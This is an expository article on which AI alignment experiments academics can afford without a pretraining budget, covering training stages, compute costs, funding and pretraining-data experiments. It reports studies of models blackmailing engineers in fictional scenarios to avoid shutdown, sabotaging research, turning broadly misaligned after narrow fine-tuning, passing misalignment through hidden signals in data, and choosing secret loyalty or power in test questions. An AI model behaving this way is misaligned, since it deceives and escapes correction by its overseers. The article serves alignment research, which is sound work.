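# Which Alignment Questions Academics Can Study Without a Pretraining Budget

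## How language models are trained and where control over pretraining matters

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the experimental work is on large language models, which learn to continue text before companies train them further into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some alignment questions concern only how the finished assistant behaves, while others concern the text the model originally learned from, such as whether a model that never read stories about rogue AI would behave better as an assistant.

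In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that where safety training had left gaps, Claude fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of new stories about well-behaved AIs, and its rate of misconduct dropped. This fits their explanation but does not settle it, since the new stories might have helped whatever the cause was. Testing the effect of stories about badly behaved AIs requires training one model with them and another without. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for writing about AI in general in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models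 of 6.9 billion parameters, which few university groups can pay to train.

### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model starts from random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns to predict each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the training procedure lowers the loss

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

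where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this formula separates good conduct from bad. A villain's speech and a safety manual are both text to predict. A researcher in charge of this stage can remove documents, add them, rewrite them or change the point in training at which they appear.

Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction for a shorter time, on text that the developer has selected or on synthetic documents, which are articles, stories or papers that another model wrote to convey chosen facts or behaviour. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model family of the same name was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained on 100 billion, less than 2 percent as many. As in pretraining, the researcher chooses the documents, but midtraining can start from a checkpoint, a saved copy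 of the weights, that somebody else paid to train. The two stages produce a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet answer dependably as an assistant.

Post-training, which is everything after pretraining, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but it trains on example conversations, and the loss normally counts only the assistant's side. The researcher picks the prompts and writes or selects the answers, and the wording of those answers can matter a good deal. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down an unethical shortcut, and misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also reasoned openly about ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

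Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that does this without a separate scoring model. The researcher can change the pairs or the judge who ranks them. Side effects are easy to miss, and Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, warns that training which improves a model overall may weaken a safeguard in a particular context.

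In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researcher controls the tasks, the prompts and the reward. Because the reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, the model's starting tendencies, including those it acquired in pretraining, matter in a way they do not when it learns to copy written answers.

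### The test for needing pretraining control

A question needs control over pretraining when answering it means comparing models that read different things before post-training. "Read" here simply means "trained on".

Comparing two downloaded models rarely shows what caused a difference in their behaviour. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen learned from different text, but they also differ in architecture and post-training, and any of these could be the cause. An experiment needs arms, which are versions of one model that differ only in the thing being tested. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) applies this requirement very strictly to measure the effect of a single training example. One arm receives a 194-token passage in one row of a 256-row batch, at step 200 of 9,536. The other arm must match it bit for bit up to that step, and both runs must be free of random variation afterwards. Alignment questions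 usually concern thousands or millions of documents, so the arms don't have to match as exactly, but the same principle applies.

Midtraining is a borderline case that is useful to groups without much money. A group that downloads a checkpoint and continues training it on its own documents changes the text the model is trained on before post-training, but the results apply to text introduced late. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late exposure by inserting short first-person reflections on values into the training text, either from the first token or only at the end, with identical post-training. The late-exposure model followed the intended principles less well, and its ranking of values did not shift, but it resisted jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) as well as the early-exposure model or better. Whether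 midtraining can substitute for full pretraining therefore seems to depend on the behaviour being studied.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and study the answers |
| Weights | Run the model locally, inspect its internal activations and alter them |
| Ability to fine-tune | Train an existing model further on chosen data |
| Checkpoints plus training data | Compare the model with its earlier states and search the text it learned from |
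| Control of the pretraining run | Decide what the model reads and when |

Auditors classify access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internals, such as token probabilities) and white-box access, which includes fine-tuning. It classes training data separately, as "model information". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places both training data and custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access. These schemes are for people who judge finished models, so they don't need a level for control over how a model was made. The order in the table is only approximate, because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, which means a researcher can fine-tune it without having the weights.

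Researchers can test whether an assistant behaves worse when the prompt gives it a different name using only its outputs. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. They take this as a sign that the model had drifted away from its safety-trained character. They may be right, but the outputs alone cannot rule out other explanations. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that misalignment studies with too few causal interventions tend to read too much into behaviour.

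With access to a model's weights, researchers can intervene on its activations to test whether an internal pattern is enough on its own to cause broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that injecting a small set of activation directions into an otherwise unmodified model as it answered caused broad misbehaviour, which increased with the strength of the injection.

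Emergent misalignment is the standard example of a question that researchers can study with fine-tuning alone. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning and meets three conditions. The increase must appear on prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning, the bad content must also fall outside that subject, and the change must be in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. A model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives more bad medical advice does not qualify. In the first demonstration, which the paper recounts, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it then suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

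Researchers can study how fine-tuning data affects misbehaviour without controlling pretraining, because the test and control models can start from the same finished model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls' behaviour barely changed. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate of misbehaviour, the average shift in the other models ranged widely, from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. They trained each combination of model and dataset with only one random seed, so some of this variation could be chance. Qwen's near-zero result may also be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's architecture untouched.

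It is harder to say why some models are much more susceptible than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models worse affected, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size. Part of the answer may lie in a model's earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its activations beforehand, including those of the pretrained model. By the test above, whether narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour is a fine-tuning question, but what in a model's earlier training data made it vulnerable is a pretraining question, no matter how many finished models a group fine-tunes.

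Two other questions need only fine-tuning. One is whether a trait can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned "teacher" model wrote sequences of numbers, and training on them could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666. The other question is how rapidly models forget safety constraints as fine-tuning continues, which comes from *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) offers a partial answer. After harmful fine-tuning, the score of a model with earlier reinforcement learning on beneficial traits fell by 0.08 on a misalignment evaluation, compared with 0.36 for the same model without that training.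 Because the comparison model had simply skipped this stage, a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have given the same protection.

With checkpoints and training data, researchers can look for what in training caused a model's behavior. The interpretability company Goodfire found that DPO on two open preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, made models substantially more likely to respond to harmful queries, and tracing such an effect to particular examples requires access to the data. UK AISI also asks whether there are critical periods in which a model forms most of its goal-like representations, which researchers can look for by comparing a series of checkpoints. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that too much research studies only the finished model. Comparing checkpoints shows when something changed, but not what would have happened with different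 text. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to test this, in which the researcher alters documents in a batch of the original data and retrains on that batch from the checkpoint just before it. This gives a causal answer for one stretch of training, which is more than the data alone can provide but less than control of the full run would allow.

Other questions depend on the whole pretraining run. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started adding safety material after 0, 20 or 60 percent of a 600-billion-token budget. The best starting point depended on how they generated answers from the model. Fine-tuning one finished model could not have shown this, because the order of its pretraining data is already fixed. The opening question about rogue AI stories also depends on the whole run.

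Researchers also need control over pretraining to study whether a disposition planted there survives reinforcement learning. Planting the disposition by fine-tuning and then applying reinforcement learning is a worthwhile experiment, but it measures how long a fine-tuned disposition lasts, and a pretrained one may well last a different length of time. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviours from pretraining were harder to remove by post-training than behaviours learned later. A proper test compares two base models pretrained on different text after putting both through identical post-training, including reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues stopped after preference training, so their experiment did not cover reinforcement learning.

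The nearest evidence comes from late-stage training on documents, and it conflicts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gave a model documents favouring a rule-following motive over a profit-seeking one. After fine-tuning on written examples, the model followed the rules 34 percent more than a control model. When reinforcement learning without written reasoning replaced those examples, the difference was 8 percent. Different rewards may explain the conflict. In the Anthropic study, the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while the tasks of Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that fitted either motive. If so, whether a disposition survives reinforcement learning depends as much on what is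 rewarded as on how deeply the disposition is established.

### Measuring persistence

Persistence is how much of a difference created before post-training remains after it. As a ratio:

persistence = (gap between two arms after post-training) ÷ (gap between them before it).

Suppose, as an invented example, that base model A was trained on stories about rogue AI and chooses the harmful action in 40 percent of test scenarios, while base model B was not trained on them and chooses it in 20 percent. After identical post-training, the rates are 15 and 10 percent. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so persistence, the share of the gap that remains, is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A value of 1 would mean the whole gap remained, a value above 1 that post-training widened it, and a negative value that model B now has the higher rate. The initial gap has to be clearly larger than chance variation, or the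 ratio will vary widely by chance.

The persistence ratio is misleading when both arms' misbehaviour rates are close to zero. Suppose heavier post-training had brought arm A down to 0.4 percent and arm B to 0.2 percent. The gap would be 0.2 points and persistence would be 0.01, which suggests that the stories no longer matter, yet arm A would still misbehave twice as often as arm B, as it did at the start. Once both rates are below 1 percent, the gap must be under 1 point, so persistence must be under 0.05 regardless of the stories' effect. Calculated from log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of misbehaving divided by the chance of not misbehaving), persistence would be about 0.71. That estimate would also be unreliable, because in a test of 1,000 scenarios it would rest on four failures in arm A and two in arm B. Such a test could show that post-training made misbehaviour rare in both arms,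 but not whether the difference between them was gone.

Real models already reach this floor. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0 percent on the tests that include the blackmail scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios. Despite these similar rates, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often in situations far from that training. A second test that still catches some misbehaviour in both arms is therefore more useful than a more precise measurement on the first.

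A similar problem occurs at the top of the scale, where a rate that is already high has little room to rise. Domingues and colleagues correct for this by dividing each rise by the room that was left, (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r), where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. A rise from 60 to 80 percent therefore counts as 0.5. They also publish the raw rates so that readers can check what the correction did. A persistence ratio likewise needs all four of its rates printed beside it, so that readers can see a floor.

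## What pretraining costs and what academics can afford

Comparing two base models trained on different text requires pretraining both, and preferably several copies of each. Researchers measure the computation in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that trains most language models, running for an hour. Pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model like those of Tice and colleagues takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. A typical university researcher can get roughly four GPUs for a week, or 672 GPU-hours.

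### What academics have to work with

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 percent said their cluster could not run one job across several machines, which rules out most large training runs. Only 17 percent reported pretraining experiments, on models with under a billion parameters. These percentages reflect 2024 hardware and are rough, since respondents volunteered through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth.

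Papers published in those years show a similar pattern. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Papers on pretraining, 13 percent of the total, used significantly more GPUs than papers on later stages. The study gives its sample size as 6,517 papers in one place and 5,889 in another, and only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used.

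Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, followed the trend up to 2025 in 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. The peak speed of the median reported setup rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is about the speed of four A100s, the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2020. Most of the growth came from newer chips and setups of moderate size. Even in 2025, only 12 percent of the papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more.

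University clusters are growing much more slowly than companies' machines. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts annual growth at about 18 percent for US university clusters, 43 percent for national laboratories and 78 percent for industry. At those rates, a university's capacity slightly more than doubles in five years, while a company's grows almost eighteenfold. The survey covers large installations at about 50 leading research universities, so researchers elsewhere probably have less.

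An earlier survey, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), found little sign of such a gap. It collected 410 complete and 123 partial responses from US AI researchers, mostly in mid-2022. Academics had spent less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups' GPU-hours did not differ significantly. Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge or talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of computing power. In the previous two years, 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of computing power. However, academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their need for computing power had grown faster than their access to it.

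Part of the disagreement may come from measuring compute in GPU hours. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use cheaper and slower GPUs, and an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that in NeurIPS 2021 papers, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. The 2022 survey also predates ChatGPT and covered all of AI, including robotics and computer vision. The gap was already wide among large language and image-generating models. Of 23 such models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, industry labs working alone produced 16 and academic institutions working alone produced one.

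More GPUs do not ensure that a paper has influence, either. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 percent of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the hardware capability that Chen and colleagues could measure, but only 27 to 32 percent of citations. After adjustment for year, venue and topic, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. These results are encouraging for academics in general, but they provide little evidence about pretraining experiments, because researchers choose questions that fit their machines and the citation data exclude pretraining comparisons that nobody could afford to run.

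Self-reported GPU data have other limits. Hao and colleagues asked first authors what GPUs they had actually used and compared the answers with their papers. In the 140 cases where both figures existed, 46 percent of authors gave a higher number than the one in the paper, 15 percent gave a lower one and 39 percent gave the same. Some authors explained that they had used the extra GPUs for experiments left out of the final paper. Chen and colleagues measure only the largest setup in each paper, not how long it ran, so eight GPUs borrowed for an afternoon look the same as eight GPUs used for two months. Such data can show what kind of machine researchers have and how that has changed, but they are much weaker evidence of how much computation a project took, and they cannot show which projects researchers gave up.

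### The price of a run

The cost of a training run depends on the size of the model and on how much text it reads. A standard language model needs roughly

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weights. Halving the text therefore saves as much as halving the model.

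Several developers have published enough detail to work out the GPU-hours. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which announced a suite of small research models in November 2026, pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, or 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours. The largest takes about a week on 128 of them, or 128 × 168 = 21,504 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues used H100s, an older Nvidia GPU. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining Olmo 3 32B, also on H100s, took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. Midtraining and training on long documents took about two and a half more days, bringing the total to about 1.04 million GPU-hours. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports two runs that took far fewer GPU-hours on the GH200, whose GPU belongs to the same generation as the H100.

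GPU rental prices vary a good deal between sellers. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The latest figure for the B300 is an implied price of $10.85 an hour on 28 November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The table below uses $3.53 for the H100 and the GH200 and $10.85 for the B300. At the transaction price, the costs in the H100 and GH200 rows would be about a fifth lower.

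One run per arm is rarely enough, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. If results from repeated runs of one arm have a standard deviation of s, the measured difference between two arms with n runs each has a standard error of s√(2/n). That is 0.63s with five runs per arm and 1.41s with one, and a single run per arm gives no way to estimate s. The table therefore also lists the cost of ten runs, which covers two arms with five seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). The last column shows how long those ten runs would take on one machine with eight GPUs of the type listed.

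| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | GPU | GPU-hours per run | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 423 billion | B300 | 192 | $2,100 | $21,000 | 10 days |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | GH200 | 233 | $820 | $8,200 | 12 days |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | GH200 | 1,700 | $6,000 | $60,000 | 3 months |
| 6.9 billion | 500 billion | H100 | 20,000 | $71,000 | $710,000 | 2.9 years |
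| 2.7 billion | 5.07 trillion | B300 | 21,504 | $233,000 | $2.3 million | 3.1 years |
| 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | H100 | 1.04 million | $3.7 million | $37 million | 148 years |

A group with one good eight-GPU machine could thus finish all ten runs at a billion parameters in under two weeks if each model was trained on only about 32 billion tokens. The same ten runs at the scale of Tice and colleagues would occupy that machine for almost three years. Many groups have older chips and would need longer. In the 2024 survey, only 10 percent of respondents had access to H100s.

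Training cost depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. The billion-parameter model in the table is cheaper to train than the 275-million-parameter one because it is trained on about a thirteenth as much text. A group that can accept a less capable model can reduce the amount of training text before reducing the number of parameters, although a model trained on very little text may not show the behaviour being studied.

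GPU-hours on different chips are not interchangeable either. The 2.7-billion and 6.9-billion runs took nearly the same number of GPU-hours, but by the formula above the smaller model's run involved more than three times as much arithmetic. This was possible mainly because a B300 is much faster than an H100. A B300 also costs about three times as much to rent, so the cost per operation was similar. Consumer graphics cards cost far less per hour. A small lab trained *Puro-2B* (2026), a model of about two billion parameters, in about 22,500 GPU-hours on RTX 5090 cards and puts the cost within $5,090, or about 23 cents per GPU-hour. Olmicro's largest model took slightly fewer GPU-hours and would cost about 46 times as much at the B300 price, but each of its GPU-hours involved far more arithmetic.

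The table also leaves out the work done before the final run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the development of the whole Olmo 3 family at 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which the final training runs took 18 percent. The rest went on failed runs, searches for good settings and tests of individual design choices. In the pretraining stage, every hour of final training came with about two hours of such work. A university group that copies a published recipe can skip most of this work, though probably not all. *LinMix* reports about 34,000 GPU-hours for its experiments and estimates about 51,000 for the whole project.

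Measuring persistence also requires post-training every copy. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stages specific to the ordinary assistant took about 4,200 GPU-hours, and those specific to the version that reasons at length took about 10,000. These stages would add roughly 20 percent and 50 percent, respectively, to a 20,000-hour pretraining run. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning takes the most compute because the model has to write very many long answers. Morrison and colleagues attribute 87 percent of the energy used in this stage of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's training to writing those answers. This gives academics a practical reason to stop after preference training, even though the effect of reinforcement learning is one of the more important open questions about persistence.

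Compute budgets can go out of date quickly. The price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Ettinger and colleagues estimated that all 56 days of Olmo 3 32B's training, including post-training, cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. At $3.53, it would cost $4.9 million. A grant budgeted when prices were low could pay for far fewer runs than planned.

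Most academics do not rent at all, and owning is much cheaper for anyone who can keep the machine busy. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with eight H100s at $250,000 in 2024. If it ran continuously for five years, the hardware would cost about 71 cents per GPU-hour, a fifth of the advertised rent, although electricity and staff would add to that. Researchers on shared university clusters also have to wait for GPUs. One respondent to the survey said the wait could sometimes reach two or three days, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines.

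Better use of the hardware also helps. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of Pythia-1B, a model from an older research suite, and estimated how long the full run would take. On four A100s it would take 41 days with default settings, and 18 days with the fastest combination they found of standard software techniques, none of which changes the experiment. Four H100s would train the model in 8 days on a machine costing $130,000, while two RTX 3090 gaming cards would take 108 days on a machine costing $4,000. These estimates assume uninterrupted training, and Khandelwal and colleagues warn that real runs may take somewhat longer.

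### Who pays for larger runs

For a design like the ten-run, 6.9-billion-parameter one, academics usually need time on someone else's machine, and governments provide some of it. Britain's Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol, has more than 5,000 GPUs. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers access to government and company computers. A machine with 5,000 GPUs could finish the design's 200,000 GPU-hours in 40 hours if it did nothing else, but alignment researchers have to compete with other applicants for time.

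A few universities are also buying machines on this scale. Shu and colleagues report that Texas A&M is investing $45 million in a cluster with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation. The ten-run design would need the whole cluster for about 11 days. A single research group is unlikely to get the whole cluster, but it might get a tenth of it for four months.

Even with access to GPUs, academics need specialist engineers to run hundreds of them as one system. Besiroglu and colleagues describe such engineers as uncommon in academia, where PhD students often work alone or in small teams. Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidised computing could even worsen inequality if nothing is done about shortages of talent and data, since it would mostly help the groups that already have both. Besiroglu and colleagues are more favourable to publicly provided computing, but they want it to prioritise work that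 industry is likely to neglect, such as safety and interpretability.

Another way to spend public money is to pay one organisation to train models and release everything openly. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, $152 million to build open AI models and infrastructure for science, $77 million of it from Nvidia. The project's cluster of B300s began operating in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Ai2 argues there that open release makes each GPU-hour more useful, because other groups can build on its checkpoints and need not repeat its failed experiments. This argument is strong for questions that researchers can study with checkpoints and training data, but weaker for questions that need a new pretraining run, because Ai2 decides what data its models are trained on.

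Spread over the project's five years, the sum comes to about $30 million a year. At advertised rental prices, that would pay for fewer than ten runs of Olmo 3 32B, and the project has other expenses.

Philanthropy pays for much of Ai2's remaining work. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the institute in 2014, and its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. In May 2026 GeekWire reported that the fund had stopped giving Ai2 an overall annual budget and was funding individual proposals instead. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the change had contributed to a series of departures.

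The first of these came in March, when Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale of AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said "extreme-scale open model research" was extraordinarily expensive and very hard to do inside a nonprofit. He added that the board had to consider whether keeping up with the technology companies was the best use of philanthropic money. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive.

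By mid-May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including Farhadi and the core of the Olmo team. Eight of the ten people GeekWire named co-wrote the Olmo 3 report. Losing them may hurt a project like this more than losing money would, since people who know why a training recipe works are hard to replace even when the recipe is public.

Ai2 described the losses as a small number of departures, said that its mission "remains unchanged" and pointed to the new cluster as evidence of momentum. Hilf had said in March that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded and that the NSF project would go ahead as agreed. Noah Smith, who leads that project, stayed. The release of Olmicro in November, with its training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, supports the claim that Ai2 is still committed to fully open models, but it is weaker evidence of a commitment to large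 ones. The biggest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Olmo 3 32B. Because Ai2 designed the suite for researchers with modest hardware, its size does not show whether Ai2 will train another model on the scale of Olmo 3.

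## Experiments that pretrain models from scratch on altered data

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models on text paired with scores for how well it matched human preferences. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Pretraining* that these models, which had roughly 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than models that were fine-tuned instead. Models of that size are too weak to make useful assistants, so later groups tried the idea on larger ones and measured how much of the effect remained after post-training.

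### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues altered the text about AI in a model's training data. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained it on 50 billion tokens, mostly from longer or higher-quality documents.

- The unfiltered arm read ordinary text, including whatever it contained about AI.
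- The filtered arm read the same text with almost everything about AI taken out.
- The misaligned-AI arm read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose a harmful action. These made up about 1 percent of its tokens.
- The aligned-AI arm read the ordinary text plus the same share of synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well.

The filter was a list of nearly 700 terms. Some, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough to remove a document on their own. Others worked only in combination, so a document that mentioned a robot was removed if it also contained a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which Tice and colleagues replaced with random repeats of the remaining documents. They wanted the filter to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of hostile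 AIs and other non-human minds, and accepted many false positives to achieve this. One flagged document was a podcast transcript in which a guest imagined humans at war with another intelligent species. Because the list also covered neutral technical terms, the filtered arm shows the effect of removing almost all text about AI, good or bad, and doesn't isolate the effect of stories about bad AIs.

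To measure behaviour, the group had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Articles, essays and podcasts were the sources for 2,671 of the questions, and a textbook was the source for the other 1,503.

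Other language models wrote the synthetic documents from the article questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action and about as many in which it takes the aligned one, in forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The group wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not cover.

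Base models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so each question appeared in eight formats (four wordings, each with the two options in both orders). The table gives the average percentage of misaligned choices. The models in the "after" columns all received the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on more than 250,000 preference pairs.

| Arm | Article questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
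|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Misaligned-AI documents | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Aligned-AI documents | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

Before post-training, the aligned-AI documents had by far the largest effect, cutting misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 to 9 percent. Filtering cut them to 31 percent, while the misaligned-AI documents raised them to 51 percent. On the textbook questions, the aligned-AI documents helped almost as much, but the rate with the misaligned-AI documents was 40 percent, the same as in the unfiltered arm.

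### How much survived post-training

Calculating a persistence ratio requires rates measured under the same prompt before and after post-training, and the prompt matters a good deal here. The base models' prompt described them as an artificial intelligence. Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models under four prompts, and the table uses the closest match, "You are an AI assistant". On the article questions, the gap between the unfiltered and aligned-AI arms was 44.7 − 9.2 = 35.5 points before post-training and 41.0 − 12.4 = 28.6 points after it, so persistence was 28.6 ÷ 35.5 = 0.81. On the textbook questions it was 0.87. For the filtered arm, persistence was 0.70 on the article questions and 0.73 on the textbook questions.

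Mixing prompts would have given a lower ratio. Without any system prompt, the post-trained gap on the article questions was 21.7 points, or 0.61 of the base models' 35.5. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ratio is 0.68. Some of that apparent loss comes from the change of prompt. Even the 0.81 figure comes from an imperfect match, because the wording of the questions changed slightly between the two tests. None of these rates is close enough to zero to distort the ratio much, and a calculation from log-odds gives 0.77.

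The persistence of about 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds because this post-training hardly changed the behaviour being measured. Under the matched prompt, the unfiltered arm's misaligned choices fell by less than 4 points. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training data dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while their questions were about AIs that deceive people or seek power. They give the same reason for the aligned-AI arm getting slightly worse, from 9.2 to 12.4 percent. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed much more of the gap.

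Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, which is about the same size but was trained on far more text, chose the misaligned action in 13.6 percent of the article questions under the same prompt. This is close to the aligned-AI arm's 12.4 percent, even though Olmo 3 had no aligned-AI documents added to its pretraining data. The two models differ in too many ways for a causal comparison, but the similar scores leave open the possibility that better training would provide the same benefit without the documents.

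### Why documents about bad AIs ended up helping

The misaligned-AI arm produced the strangest result in the experiment. It was the worst of the four arms before post-training, but afterwards it made misaligned choices only 26.8 percent of the time, 14.2 points less than the unfiltered arm. Its persistence on the article questions is −14.2 ÷ 6.1 = −2.3. The ratio isn't useful for the textbook questions, because the initial gap was only half a point. The final gap on those questions was larger, at nearly 20 points in the misaligned-AI arm's favour.

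Tice and colleagues suggest that training a model early on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The idea comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested something similar with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, with two seeds at each step. Each run took at most 12 hours on 16 H100s, or 192 GPU-hours, so many university groups could repeat the experiment.

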